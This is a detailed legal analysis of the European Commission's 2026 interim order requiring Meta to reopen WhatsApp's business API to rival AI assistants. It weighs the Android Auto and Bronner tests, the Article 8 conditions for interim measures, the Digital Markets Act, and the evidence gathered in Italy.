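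The AGCM fined Google more than €102 million in 2021. It treated Google's own map app as a potential competitor to JuicePass because the app might in the future offer the JuicePass functions it still lacked, according to Clifford Chance's *EU court rules Android Auto must ensure app interoperability* (2025). Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 102.

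Android Auto was probably not indispensable in the *Bronner* sense, since drivers could use JuicePass on their phones. The Italian court had asked whether access could be indispensable if it only made an app more convenient. The Court of Justice instead asked whether access had to be indispensable at all. According to *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, a critical analysis in the journal *European Papers*, the Court may have done this because it expected Google to win under *Bronner*.

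The European Court of Justice ruled that access to a platform need not be indispensable if the company developed the platform intending to let others use it. The full judgment, *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), explains that such a company has already accepted the cost of building something for others, so making it admit one more company does not fundamentally change its business model. To decide what a platform is for, a court can consider whether the owner has already let other companies use it. Google had, so *Bronner*'s indispensability condition did not apply.

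According to the law firm Ashurst, that condition now applies only if the dominant company owns the infrastructure and developed it solely for its own business.

### What an authority has to show instead

Even when the authority need not prove that access is indispensable, it must still show that the refusal could exclude, hinder or delay a product that competes, at least potentially, with one the dominant company offers or could offer. It must also show that the refusal restricts "competition on the merits" (roughly, competition through better products or lower prices) and could therefore harm consumers.

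The authority needs tangible evidence that the refusal could restrict competition, and any doubt counts in the company's favor. It does not have to prove that the refusal drove anyone out of the market. Google pointed out that Enel X and other makers of charging apps had stayed in the market and perhaps grown. The European Court of Justice accepted that this might suggest the refusal was harmless but held that it was not conclusive, because the market might have grown even more if Google had given access.

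Growth among AI assistants since January 2026 would therefore help Meta but would not clear it. Meta also cannot defeat the case simply by showing that its competitors found ways to limit the damage. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* criticizes this part of the ruling because a competitor that can easily use another platform may suffer little harm. The objection is reasonable, and under the new test it is probably the best way for Meta to use its argument that competitors have other routes to users.

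The Court also made it easier to bring cases about markets that are still developing, because a competition authority can identify such a market without defining its exact boundaries. The Commission therefore does not have to decide whether, for example, a search assistant like Perplexity belongs in the same market as Luzia.

### Accepted reasons for refusing, and payment

Under *Android Auto*, a company can still justify refusing access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it would be impossible for other technical reasons, according to the European Court of Justice's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). The lack of a template does not by itself justify a refusal. If the company can make one safely, it must do so within a reasonable time.

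The company must first put forward a justification, and the authority must then show why it fails. Google's justification did not convince the Consiglio di Stato, which saw an internal document suggesting that Google had kept JuicePass out as a matter of policy, not for security. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports that the court upheld the decision in substance on 29 October 2025. This was two weeks after Meta changed WhatsApp's terms.

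The Court of Justice also allows the platform's owner to ask for payment, which must be "fair and proportionate" (quoted in Castillo de la Torre, 2025). The amount should reflect the needs of the company asking for access, the actual cost of the development work and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit. Castillo de la Torre, a director in the Commission's Legal Service, was giving his personal views in this presentation, *Android Auto (C-233/23)*.

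This leaves much of the WhatsApp case unsettled. The Court was discussing payment for building a new template, whereas the assistants already worked on WhatsApp and Meta wanted to charge for each message. Meta can still rely on the principle that access need not be free, but that principle does not justify every price, and the Commission treated Meta's fee as another refusal of access.

### The two tests applied to WhatsApp

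| Condition | WhatsApp under *Bronner* | WhatsApp under *Android Auto* |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensability | Necessary. Meta probably wins, because assistants also have websites, their own apps and other messaging apps. | Unnecessary if Meta developed the API for other companies to use. |
| Effect on competition | The ban must be likely to eliminate all competition from the assistant that lost access. This is implausible for ChatGPT but possible for a small provider. | The ban must be capable of excluding, hindering or delaying a competing assistant. The Commission probably wins, at least for small providers. |
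| Justification | Meta loses if it has no objective justification. | The same, and technical problems must threaten security or integrity, or make access impossible. |
| Payment | Bronner offered to pay, and the Court did not have to set a price. | Meta may ask for a fair and proportionate payment. |

The result depends on whether access to WhatsApp must be indispensable. An assistant's own app is a less convenient but real alternative to WhatsApp, roughly as the post was to Mediaprint's morning newspaper delivery. Showing that it could never build a messaging app as large as WhatsApp would not help Luzia, because it can reach people without one.

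Under *Android Auto*, the Commission's case is in some ways stronger than the AGCM's case against Google. Meta AI already competes directly with ChatGPT and Luzia, while Google Maps was partly a potential competitor to JuicePass. Meta also didn't need to build a new template, because the assistants already worked on WhatsApp.

It is weaker in another way. A driver cannot safely pick up a phone to use JuicePass while driving, so the car's screen offered something the phone did not. Someone who wants ChatGPT can usually close WhatsApp and open another app. The Commission needs evidence that enough people won't switch apps for the ban to hinder competition, though it does not need to show that switching is impossible.

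The Consiglio di Stato found it enough that Google's refusal could limit JuicePass's ability to build up its own users. A ban on new assistants in an app that many people open every day would probably meet the same test. But the Consiglio di Stato's reading does not bind the EU courts, which could require more.

### Developed for others, and previously open to them

In June 2026 the Commission described Meta's conduct as refusing access to infrastructure that the company had developed for third parties and previously opened to them (EUbusiness).

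Which test applies depends on whom Meta developed the API for. If Meta developed it for other companies, *Android Auto* applies and access need not be indispensable. If Meta had built it only for its own business, *Bronner* would apply and the Commission would probably lose.

This half looks fairly easy to establish. Airlines, for example, use the API to reach their customers, and Meta AI doesn't use it at all. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) notes that, under *Android Auto*, if an owner already gives some companies access, admitting more does not fundamentally change its business model.

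The assistants' earlier access is evidence of what the API was for. It also makes it harder for Meta to argue that hosting them is technically impossible or incompatible with its business. Castillo de la Torre points out that sudden changes of conduct have raised suspicion under EU competition law before.

The earlier access also means that one of the main criticisms of the *Android Auto* judgment does not apply to assistants that were already on WhatsApp. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues that making a company admit a competitor it has never dealt with interferes more with its property than making it improve the terms for one it has already admitted. Google had never let JuicePass onto Android Auto, whereas Meta had already admitted the assistants that lost access in January 2026. The criticism still applies to start-ups that had never offered an assistant on WhatsApp.

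However, past supply does not usually create a duty to continue. Schrepel, who compared 108 Commission decisions and court judgments on access, found that in earlier cases the authorities weighed past supply within the ordinary law on refusals. In one of them, about spare parts for watches, the Commission held that past supply was not enough on its own. In the WhatsApp decision, past access is part of the reason for not applying that law. The decision calls the October ban "an outright refusal to provide access" but holds that the special test for refusals to supply is not pertinent.

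*Android Auto* also concerned an outright refusal, and the Court still did not require access to be indispensable. The Commission's approach is new mainly because nobody has tested how it uses the judgment. Of the 676 Commission decisions that Schrepel examined, only this one cites *Android Auto*.

### Does *Android Auto* go too far?

Some scholars think the judgment has left little of *Bronner*. The legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, as summarized by PYMNTS, argues that *Bronner* itself would probably have been decided differently under *Android Auto*. The facts give his argument some support, because Mediaprint was already delivering another publisher's paper, *Wirtschaftsblatt*. If admitting one outsider shows that a company built its infrastructure for outsiders, Mediaprint's delivery service might meet that test. Mediaprint could reply that it had built the service for its own papers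 and added *Wirtschaftsblatt* only as part of a larger contract that included printing.

Stylianou (2026), in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, argues that the Court may have moved "too far too fast". *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* would limit the ruling to digital platforms, which would not help Meta. Meta could make more use of that paper's objection that almost every digital platform relies on outsiders at some point, so the exception could leave little of the rule. The first iPhone, for example, did not run other companies' apps, and Amazon opened its marketplace to other sellers only years after it started.

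Castillo de la Torre thinks these fears are overblown. He sees *Bronner* as an exception that the Court has declined to apply in many cases, not as a general right to refuse access. He also stresses the facts of *Android Auto*, in which a dominant company delayed a promising competitor while developing its own product and using its platform to distribute that product. That description would fit the Commission's case against Meta quite well, though his slides, dated 27 October 2025, do not discuss WhatsApp. He works for the Commission, so his reading is informed but hardly neutral.

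The law could change in Meta's favor. In April 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that *Bronner* could apply to a gas pipeline paid for with public money. Schrepel reports that the case was still pending in November. It concerns a different exception to *Bronner*, so Meta would benefit only if the Court's judgment addressed refusals of access more broadly.

### Did Meta build the API for chatbots?

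Meta can argue that it opened the API to let businesses serve their customers, and never meant it to distribute chatbots. On this view, letting in airlines and hotels does not make the API a platform for every company with something to offer WhatsApp's users. Meta still admits those businesses, and has excluded only a use it did not plan for.

According to the published decision, Meta developed the API for third parties and kept it open to them from at least May 2022 until the policy change. Luzia had been using it for two and a half years by then. Meta's long delay in writing an exclusion into the contract suggests that it did not originally intend to keep such companies out.

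*Android Auto* also makes Meta's argument difficult. Google had templates only for media and messaging apps, but the Court did not treat the platform as built only for them. It looked at the platform as a whole and held that Google might have to make a template for a new category. On Ibáñez Colomo's reading, a company that deals with outsiders in one market cannot justify refusing them in a related one by arguing that access is not indispensable. If that is right, Meta could not use its dealings with airlines to show that the API was closed to AI assistants.

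Meta can still argue that its case differs from the Android Auto case. Android Auto exists to put apps on a car's screen, and JuicePass was another app for drivers. An assistant that answers questions on any subject is less like a hotel's customer service than JuicePass was like a music app. The Court has not explained how broadly to describe a platform's purpose. Meta has a chance of having the *Bronner* test applied if the EU courts describe the API as a tool for customer service, but very little chance if they describe it as a way for companies to exchange messages with WhatsApp's users.

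Google drew a similar distinction in Italy, arguing that Android was open but that Android Auto was a separate, closed platform. The Consiglio di Stato rejected this argument, partly because Google had let another company's app, Kakao, onto Android Auto. Luzia and ChatGPT are the obvious equivalents of Kakao on WhatsApp.

### Did chatbots strain WhatsApp's systems?

Meta's technical argument is that general-purpose assistants strain systems it did not design for them. This is plausible in principle, since a hotel guest may send three messages about a booking, while a ChatGPT user may send dozens in an evening. If the extra traffic slowed WhatsApp or made it less reliable, Meta could try to justify the ban as protecting the platform's integrity.

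The decision rejected this argument, MLex reported, and the ban's terms support that conclusion. The ban depended on an assistant's purpose rather than how many messages it sent, so it covered a start-up with a hundred users but not an airline with millions of customers. A limit on messages would have dealt with the strain more directly.

Meta's later conduct also makes it hard to argue that access was technically impossible. In March 2026 it let the assistants back in for a fee, then told the Commission it would restore free access for a month from 13 May while the two discussed a settlement. Meta can still make an argument about cost. If assistants need extra servers and support staff, it can ask them to pay for these, and figures on the extra traffic would help show how much they should pay.

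Mediaprint similarly argued in 1998 that its delivery service could not carry every Austrian newspaper. The Court did not have to decide whether this justified refusing access, because Bronner had already failed to show that the service was indispensable. Meta may not be able to avoid the question that way, so it will probably need detailed evidence about its systems in the main investigation.

### Would forced access discourage investment?

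Companies have less reason to build expensive platforms if competitors can demand access to them. Meta pays to run WhatsApp and has spent years gaining users, and it can argue that OpenAI wants to benefit from that work while competing with Meta AI.

The decision replies that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". According to Schrepel, it adds that a company that has voluntarily opened such a platform cannot later argue that access would weaken its incentive to invest. He thinks this goes further than *Android Auto*, which gave the investment argument less weight but did not rule it out in those terms.

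The reply works well for the money Meta has already spent. Meta built the API and opened it without being ordered to, and readmitting Luzia cannot change that decision. But a dominant company that is considering opening a new service to outside developers as an experiment may decide not to if it knows that it may never be able to close the service to competitors again. Developers would then lose access that they would otherwise have had for at least a few years.

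It is hard to say how often this would happen. Companies usually open platforms because outsiders make them more useful, and that reason would remain. WhatsApp, for example, is more useful to people if they can message their airline there. But a company may want to admit airlines without taking on a lasting duty to admit its competitors, and under *Android Auto* it has no certain way to do that.

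The Advocate General in *Android Auto* saw a financial contribution from the company seeking access as a way to protect the owner's incentive to innovate. If Meta can earn a fair return from assistants, having to admit them should discourage its future investments much less. The investment argument is therefore stronger against an order for free access than against access itself. The June order is temporary, though, so it cannot do as much damage as a permanent one.

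### Self-preferencing and tying

The Commission could instead have built its case on self-preferencing, which means that a company treats its own product better than its competitors' products on a platform it controls. In the Google Shopping case, Google treated its own price-comparison service better than rival services in its search results. The European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision against Google in 2024, but did not make all self-preferencing unlawful.

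The Court did not require indispensability in *Google Shopping* either. The rival services could still appear in Google's search results, so the dispute was about the terms of their access. For the period after March 2026, the Commission could fall back on this reasoning if a court decided that *Android Auto* did not apply to WhatsApp. It could try to treat Meta's fee as an unfair term of access, which also falls outside *Bronner*. The original ban would be harder to describe that way because it left the assistants with no access.

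The situation on WhatsApp before October 2025 was closer to Google Shopping, because rival assistants had access but Meta gave its own a more prominent place. The Commission bases its case on the refusal of access rather than on that difference in prominence, although Meta AI's continued presence helps to show that the refusal benefits Meta's own product. The Commission does take the same general approach as in Google Shopping, assessing whether the conduct departs from competition on the merits and could exclude competitors.

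Tying means making people who want one product take another with it. People who want WhatsApp also get Meta AI, and Italy's original investigation was about this. According to Wolters Kluwer, some commentators think the integration benefits users because it puts an assistant in an app they already know. An authority bringing a tying case would have to show that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products and that combining them could shut out other assistants.

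A tying case could lead to a different remedy, such as letting people remove Meta AI or assign its button to another assistant. The Commission's case is about the API, so Meta could lose without having to change the button.

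## What must the Commission show to act before its investigation ends?

Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can act on a probable infringement if waiting for the end of its investigation would risk lasting damage to competition. It therefore did not need a final answer on *Android Auto* before ordering Meta to reopen WhatsApp. The Commission has a reasonable case that Meta probably broke the law. It has a weaker case on lasting damage, which rests on the argument that the market for AI assistants could tip towards one company before a final decision. Small providers may well be in danger, but ChatGPT and Gemini have grown very quickly without relying much on WhatsApp.

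### The test in Article 8

The Commission has to establish four things before it can impose interim measures:

- The company's conduct infringes competition law at first sight.
- The matter is urgent.
- Without an order, there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.
- The order is proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than necessary and takes the company's interests into account.

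Article 8 sets out the first three conditions. The fourth comes from the courts, and Brian Cullen, whom Kirkwood cites, describes it as a balance of interests.

Damage is irreparable if the Commission could not remedy it in its final decision. Suppose it rules against Meta in 2029. It can order the company to reopen the API, but that would not bring back a start-up that closed in 2027, and surviving rivals could not easily win back users who had spent two years with another assistant. A fine would not help the start-up either, because the money goes to the EU budget.

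The damage must also be to competition. A company's losses alone do not justify an order, though a company that has lost customers can sue for compensation in a national court. It can also ask the Commission for interim measures but has no right to them, because under Article 8 the Commission acts on its own initiative.

### Four earlier cases

The EU's first regulation on enforcing competition law, from 1962, did not mention interim measures. When the Swedish manufacturer Hasselblad cut off supplies to Camera Care, a British camera retailer, the retailer asked the Commission for temporary help. The Commission replied that it had no power to act. In *Camera Care* (1980), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures, because companies could otherwise make its final decision pointless by what they did in the meantime. The Court allowed only urgent, temporary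 measures that preserved the existing situation and went no further than needed. The company concerned also had to be able to defend itself and challenge the measures in court.

These limits help explain why the Commission told Meta to return to its old terms instead of designing new ones. The law has become stricter in one respect since 1980, when serious damage to the company asking for help could be enough. Article 8 requires damage to competition, so a start-up like Agentik could not obtain an order just by showing that it was about to go bankrupt.

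*La Cinq* (1992) concerned how strong the Commission's case has to be. The European Broadcasting Union, whose members shared access to sports broadcasts, had refused to admit La Cinq, a French television channel. The Commission declined to intervene while it investigated, and the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled that decision. The Commission had required a clear and flagrant infringement, and the court considered this standard too close to the certainty needed for a final decision. The Commission had also defined irreparable damage too narrowly, by counting only damage that no later decision could remedy.

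La Cinq was already insolvent and went off the air less than three months after winning its case. The judgment helps the Commission against Meta, because some doubt about how far *Android Auto* applies does not by itself rule out an interim order.

The *IMS Health* case helps Meta. IMS sold data on medicine sales in Germany, arranged using a map that divided the country into 1,860 areas. Its competitors said that drug companies would not buy data arranged in any other way. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS to license the map to them. The court suspended the order within a few months, finding the Commission's legal assessment seriously open to doubt and the harm not irreparable, according to Steptoe. The Commission later withdrew the order.

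The similarity to Meta's case is uncomfortable for the Commission, which in both cases ordered a company to share something with competitors and relied on a debatable reading of the law on refusals of access. Two important differences are that IMS was defending a copyright, which EU law protects strongly, and that the Commission wanted IMS to grant licenses it had refused, whereas Meta only has to restore access it had already given. Still, a court could accept that the Commission only has to show a probable infringement, but find its theory too uncertain to meet that standard.

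The Commission did not impose interim measures again until October 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain clauses in its contracts with six customers. The clauses encouraged makers of television set-top boxes and modems to buy their main chips only, or almost only, from Broadcom. Competing chipmakers still had some customers, but the Commission feared they would gradually lose too much business to keep competing. Steptoe concludes from the decision that interim measures can cover harm from gradual market developments as well as immediate threats.

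This reading matters in Meta's case because not all the assistants went out of business when they lost WhatsApp. Poke, for example, was still in business almost five months later and returned to WhatsApp within two days of the order. But no court has confirmed the reading, since Broadcom settled before the General Court ruled. A judgment in Meta's appeal would probably be the first on an order under Article 8.

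#### The wrong date for Broadcom

In its June press release, the European Commission wrongly dates the Broadcom decision to 2009. Ribera gave the correct year, 2019, on the day of the order against Meta. Some news reports repeated the Commission's mistake. For example, the Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* described the order as the first such action in 17 years, when the gap was less than seven years.

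The 17-year figure exaggerates how neglected the power was, but the Commission has still rarely used it. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, called the Broadcom decision "a sign of things to come" and said she did not expect to wait another 18 years, according to *A rare show of force* (2026), an analysis by the Dutch law firm Houthoff. The Commission did not use the power again while she was in office.

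### An infringement at first sight

The Commission found that both the ban and the fee that replaced it were probably abusive. Ribera added that Meta had not convincingly justified either policy.

This part of the test is fairly easy to meet if *Android Auto* applies, because the Commission needs to show only that Meta's conduct was probably capable of hindering companies such as Luzia. If the Commission must show that access to WhatsApp is indispensable, it could lose on this part of the test without the court having to consider urgency.

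Because the standard for showing an infringement is low, companies must rely mainly on the other conditions for protection from hasty orders. Without those conditions, the Commission could impose interim measures in almost any investigation with a plausible theory.

### Could the market tip?

A market tips when one company gets so far ahead that its lead keeps growing and competitors can no longer catch up. Ribera warned that this could happen to AI assistants before the investigation ended, "as we saw in digital markets in the past". She said slow enforcement might have let dominant companies become too entrenched to challenge.

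The Commission probably argues that reopening the API after a final decision would do little good, because by then the small companies would be gone and people would be used to Meta AI. On this view, many people try Meta AI first because it is the only assistant they can easily use inside WhatsApp, and some find it good enough and never look for another. Meta AI improves with use, while its smaller competitors find it harder to raise money.

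One company can't come to dominate AI assistants as easily as messaging apps, because a person can move from Meta AI to ChatGPT without persuading her friends to move too. She can also use both and compare their answers to the same question. As long as people do this, a company's early lead is not very secure.

But a market can tip without network effects. Google's search engine became dominant even though hardly anyone chose it because their friends used it, partly because Google could improve it with data from a huge number of searches and it was the default on many devices. Ribera did not say which markets she had in mind, but search is probably the best comparison for the Commission. Users may also become less willing to switch to a rival such as Luzia as their assistant stores more about them, such as their diet, their children's names and years of travel plans.

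Steptoe puts more weight on early users and their data, which could give an assistant advantages that a later decision could not fully undo. This is a reasonable account of how the harm might happen, but it does not show how likely the harm is or how much of it would be due to WhatsApp.

### Growth without WhatsApp

The growth of the largest assistants is the best evidence against the Commission. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, and the number had doubled by October. The 50 million people OpenAI counted on WhatsApp could explain at most about an eighth of that increase, and probably much less, since some of them had joined before February or also used ChatGPT elsewhere. Google reported 400 million monthly Gemini users in May 2025 and 650 million in October. It had its own ways of reaching them, such as Android phones and its search engine.

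It is hard to see how banning rival assistants from WhatsApp was about to tip the market towards Meta AI when OpenAI and Google compete in it. Both can pay to train and advertise new models whether or not their assistants are in the app. If one assistant becomes dominant in the next few years, it could well be ChatGPT, and free access to WhatsApp would then help the market leader as well as its rivals.

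The same figures support the Commission in another way. If an assistant can double its users in eight months, a competitor shut out for four years may miss the period when people choose an assistant. Under *La Cinq* and Broadcom, the Commission also doesn't have to show that the harm is certain or immediate. But rapid change can also undo a lead. Google's long dominance in search did not stop ChatGPT from attracting hundreds of millions of people, so the harm from a Meta AI lead in 2027 might not be irreparable.

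The Commission's argument is stronger if the damage it fears is the loss of small providers. In June, Ribera spoke of companies "being forced to leave the market". A market that shrinks from a dozen credible assistants to three has arguably suffered serious damage, even if no single assistant dominates. A small company that has closed and lost its engineers to other jobs will not usually reopen because of a decision two years later.

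Judging this argument requires knowing what happened to small assistants between 15 January and 9 June 2026, when the ban and then the fee applied. The risk was real if, for example, Luzia lost half its European users and could not replace them, but Meta has a good answer if Luzia kept growing through its own app. Ribera gave no such figures. MLex's summary of the full decision confirms that the Commission saw a risk of irreparable harm in both the ban and the fee, but it gives no figures either.

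Even good figures would not show why a small assistant failed. Its model might be worse than ChatGPT's or too expensive to run, in which case access to WhatsApp would not save it. The General Court usually gives the Commission some discretion in complex economic assessments, which could help it here, but the Commission still needs evidence that losing WhatsApp made a serious difference.

### The burden on Meta

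Ribera defended the order as light, saying Meta did not have to build anything, only to "go back to what they were doing by themselves until January this year". Returning to an earlier practice fits the limits set in *Camera Care*. It also distinguishes the case from *IMS Health*, where the order would have changed the existing situation by forcing IMS to share its map.

If the order is a mistake, Meta loses some money and perhaps some users who would otherwise have chosen Meta AI, but if the Commission wrongly fails to act, the excluded companies may disappear. This comparison favors the Commission, particularly because Meta is very large and used to carry the assistants' messages for free.

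Meta's main objection is that other customers end up paying. Hausfeld reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" for the service. Meta also has no obvious way to recover the cost from OpenAI or Luzia if it wins the main case.

The burden on Meta could also become heavier than it was before the ban, because new assistants could bring much more traffic than it used to carry. Ribera hoped that many European AI start-ups would use the order to reach people on WhatsApp, which goes a little beyond preserving the situation of October 2025. A small charge based on costs would have been a milder alternative, but the Commission would have needed time to work out the amount, and interim measures are supposed to save time.

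### Why the Commission rarely uses the power

The Commission has imposed interim measures twice in the 22 years since Regulation 1/2003 began to apply. Houthoff thinks the Commission's defeat in *IMS Health* most likely contributed to the long gap before *Broadcom*. Losing in court is embarrassing and can weaken the main case if the judges criticize the Commission's legal theory early.

The standard of damage is another reason. Kirkwood reports that several people interviewed for a Commission-ordered review of antitrust enforcement, including a Commission case manager, considered it excessively hard to meet. Officials have to predict what a market will look like in several years and explain why they could not repair the damage. They can show fairly easily that a start-up is losing users, but proving that competition will never recover is much harder.

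The procedure is also slow for an emergency measure. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, the Commission largely follows the same steps as in a full case. It must also consult a committee of national competition authorities before it decides. These steps protect the accused company, which may have to change its business before anyone has proved it did something wrong.

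In Meta's case, the Commission took two months to issue its Statement of Objections, which Norton Rose Fulbright calls remarkably fast by EU standards, and another four to issue the order. It spent part of those four months on supplementary objections about the fee. A company can therefore gain time, intentionally or not, by replacing one restriction with another. The assistants had been subject to the ban or the fee for 145 days when the Commission issued the order. Italy's authority, which faces fewer procedural steps, had acted before the ban took effect for existing assistants.

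Modern competition cases are complex, which makes early action even harder. The Commission normally needs almost four years to investigate, partly because it studies the economic effects of a company's conduct in detail. To impose interim measures, it has to form a view on the market, the company's dominance and those effects within months. The researcher Carla Farinhas, cited by Kirkwood, notes that this economic approach spread at about the time Regulation 1/2003 came into force, and argues that it pushed the Commission away from early intervention.

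The long investigations are also the best argument for using interim measures more often, because few companies would need temporary protection if the Commission could finish a case in six months. Ribera said the Commission would use them again in similar circumstances, though Vestager made much the same promise in 2019.

### The planned revision of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission wants to change the regulation and has proposed ideas including faster interim measures. It began collecting views in July 2025 with its *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), which gave the third quarter of 2026 as the indicative date for the next step. The consultation closed in October 2025. According to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), 73 companies, law firms, associations and others responded.

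One option is to let the Commission impose interim measures without a full hearing. The American law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) singled this out as a significant change in a package that otherwise keeps most of the regulation. Norton Rose Fulbright thinks shorter procedures are more likely than a lower standard of damage. For example, the Commission could combine some steps or, in very urgent cases, rely on written arguments alone.

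A written procedure would have saved some time in Meta's case, but perhaps not much. The hearing took place on 5 May, less than three weeks after the supplementary objections, and the order followed five weeks later. Restarting part of the process because of the fee caused a longer delay, so simpler rules for adding new objections might save more time.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is often skeptical of competition enforcement, argued in its comments on the consultation that lower thresholds for interim measures were attractive only in theory (ICLE). The concern is reasonable because an order based on a quick and mistaken assessment can also damage a market, and a company may have to comply with it for years before a court rules. A shorter procedure is easier to defend if companies can also get a quick court decision.

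The Commission's proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026, but it did not appear to have been published by early December. In June, Digital Policy Alert's online tracker, *European Commission revision of EU antitrust procedural rules*, still listed the Commission as processing the consultation. Under the timetable in MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the text would go to the European Parliament for consultation in late 2026, and the member states would agree on it from 2027. New rules would therefore come too late for the order against Meta.

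The case could still influence them. Houthoff suggests that if the order survives in court, it may show that the existing powers are adequate, and that if the court annuls it, the case for reform becomes stronger. Whether annulment strengthens that case depends on the court's reasons. If the judges find the standard of damage impossible to meet in a young market, the Commission can ask for a different standard. If they decide that *Android Auto* does not apply to WhatsApp, a faster procedure would not have prevented the Commission's mistake.

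### Why not the Digital Markets Act?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for large digital platforms, avoids much of this difficulty. The Commission designates certain companies as gatekeepers for particular services, and they must then follow a fixed list of duties. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove that a company is dominant and has harmed competition. Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp. On 3 June 2026, six days before the interim order, the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Facebook Marketplace and upheld the one for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2026). The case did not concern WhatsApp.

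Hausfeld suggests that the Commission may have chosen competition law because the matter was serious and urgent, and the DMA allows a more deliberate approach. Steptoe has a better explanation, which is that none of the DMA's duties properly fits the case. The Commission can impose interim measures under the DMA too, but only for an apparent breach of one of those duties. These come closest:

| Duty in the DMA | What the gatekeeper must open | Why it does not help an assistant on WhatsApp |
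|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Its messaging app, to users of other messaging apps | Assistants are not messaging apps. |
| Article 6(7) | Features of its operating system or virtual assistant, to other companies' products and services | The Commission has designated WhatsApp as a messaging service. |
| Article 6(12) | Its app store, search engine or social network, to businesses on fair terms | The list does not include messaging apps. |

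Article 7 requires Meta to open WhatsApp to other services through which people communicate with each other. If Signal asked, for example, Meta would have to let Signal's users exchange messages with people on WhatsApp. The duty does not extend to Luzia, because someone who asks Luzia for a recipe is communicating with a computer. Luzia also wants to use the business API, which Article 7 does not cover.

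Article 6(12) is closer in substance. It requires fair terms for businesses on Facebook and could naturally have covered WhatsApp too, but the legislators did not include messaging. The Commission can extend some of the DMA's duties to other kinds of platform after a market investigation, for which the DMA allows 18 months. That would be a more lasting solution than an interim order, but much too slow for companies that had already lost access.

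Houthoff notes that AI assistants do not fall squarely within the DMA, "or at least not yet". Bringing them in might not solve this problem. If the Commission designated Meta AI as a virtual assistant, Meta's new duties would concern that assistant, but Luzia needs access to WhatsApp.

### AI assistants on Android

The DMA fits Google's Android much better, because Android is an operating system and Article 6(7) applies to it. On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the order against Meta, the Commission specified what Google must do for competing AI assistants. It had found that these assistants had only restricted access to important Android functions, which made it harder for them to compete with Gemini. Hausfeld reports that Google must now give them equal access to features on its Android devices.

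Google already had a duty to open Android, and the decision specified how to fulfill it, so the Commission did not have to find that Google had abused a dominant position. The duty is permanent, and Article 6(7) requires access free of charge. On WhatsApp, by contrast, assistants have free access only under a temporary order that Meta is challenging in court.

The DMA decision gives Google until 1 August 2027, more than a year after the decision, to carry out most of the measures, while Meta had five working days to comply. The reasons for the difference are largely technical, since Google has to change how Android works and Meta only had to readmit services that had already been running on WhatsApp.

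## How did Italy and Brazil respond to the same terms?

Before 15 January 2026, when the ban was due to reach assistants already on WhatsApp, Italy and Brazil both ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. The Commission's order came almost five months later. But Meta responded to the Italian order by charging assistant providers for access, and a Brazilian court suspended CADE's order for about six weeks.

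### Italy's original case

The AGCM opened case A576 on 22 July 2025, almost three months before Meta changed its terms. A week later its officials inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary with help from the financial police, according to the AGCM (2025). The case was about tying. In the AGCM's view, building Meta AI into WhatsApp had almost immediately turned millions of WhatsApp users into potential Meta AI users.

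A tying case requires two separate products. The AGCM considers WhatsApp and Meta AI separate because they meet different needs and many companies offer chatbots without a messaging app. It also feared that users would become locked in to Meta AI.

On 25 November the AGCM added the new terms to its case as a possible refusal of access, alongside the alleged tying of Meta AI to WhatsApp. It saw the two as stages of one development, in which Meta AI first got a better position in WhatsApp than outside assistants and then became the only assistant there. The AGCM also began considering interim measures against the ban on outside assistants and the latest Meta AI buttons.

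### New evidence on how much assistants needed WhatsApp

The AGCM (2025) adopted its interim decision on 22 December and published far more figures than the Commission's press releases, though it gave many as ranges to protect business secrets. It estimated that in November 2025, measured by monthly users, WhatsApp had 40–50% of the EU market for messaging apps, Messenger 20–30%, and Snapchat and Telegram 10–20% each. It put WhatsApp's EU users at 250 million or more, at least twice the number that Law360 gave for Europe. WhatsApp's users made up over 60% of the population in the EU and over 80% in Italy.

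The AGCM's market shares are rough estimates. For every app except WhatsApp, it calculated EU users by assuming that the app had the same proportion of its users in the EU as WhatsApp did. That assumption gives Line, which is popular mainly in Japan and a few other Asian countries, an implausible 10 million or more EU users. But removing Line would raise Meta's share, and WhatsApp's user count does not depend on the assumption.

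OpenAI said in evidence that most of ChatGPT's WhatsApp users had never used ChatGPT before and that almost all used it only on WhatsApp. When it sent them notifications encouraging them to switch to its app, only a tiny share of the weekly users did. This suggests that WhatsApp reached people whom ChatGPT's website and app had missed. However, they had little reason to switch while ChatGPT was still available on WhatsApp, and more of them would probably have done so once it was removed.

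OpenAI was not consistent about how many people used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. It told the AGCM that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users there, a large share of them active every week, when arguing that WhatsApp mattered, but said it had only a few million weekly users when arguing that ChatGPT did not strain WhatsApp's systems. The lower figure is under 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users worldwide.

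Luzia's evidence is more useful because the company had already tried to move its users. When it encouraged them to switch from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, its total monthly users fell by 50–60%. After the ban, it expected at most half of its WhatsApp users to follow it elsewhere, and possibly almost none. Meta replied that people now used Luzia mainly through Luzia's own app. Both claims could be true. For example, if 40% of Luzia's users were on WhatsApp and half of those moved, the company would still lose a fifth of its users.

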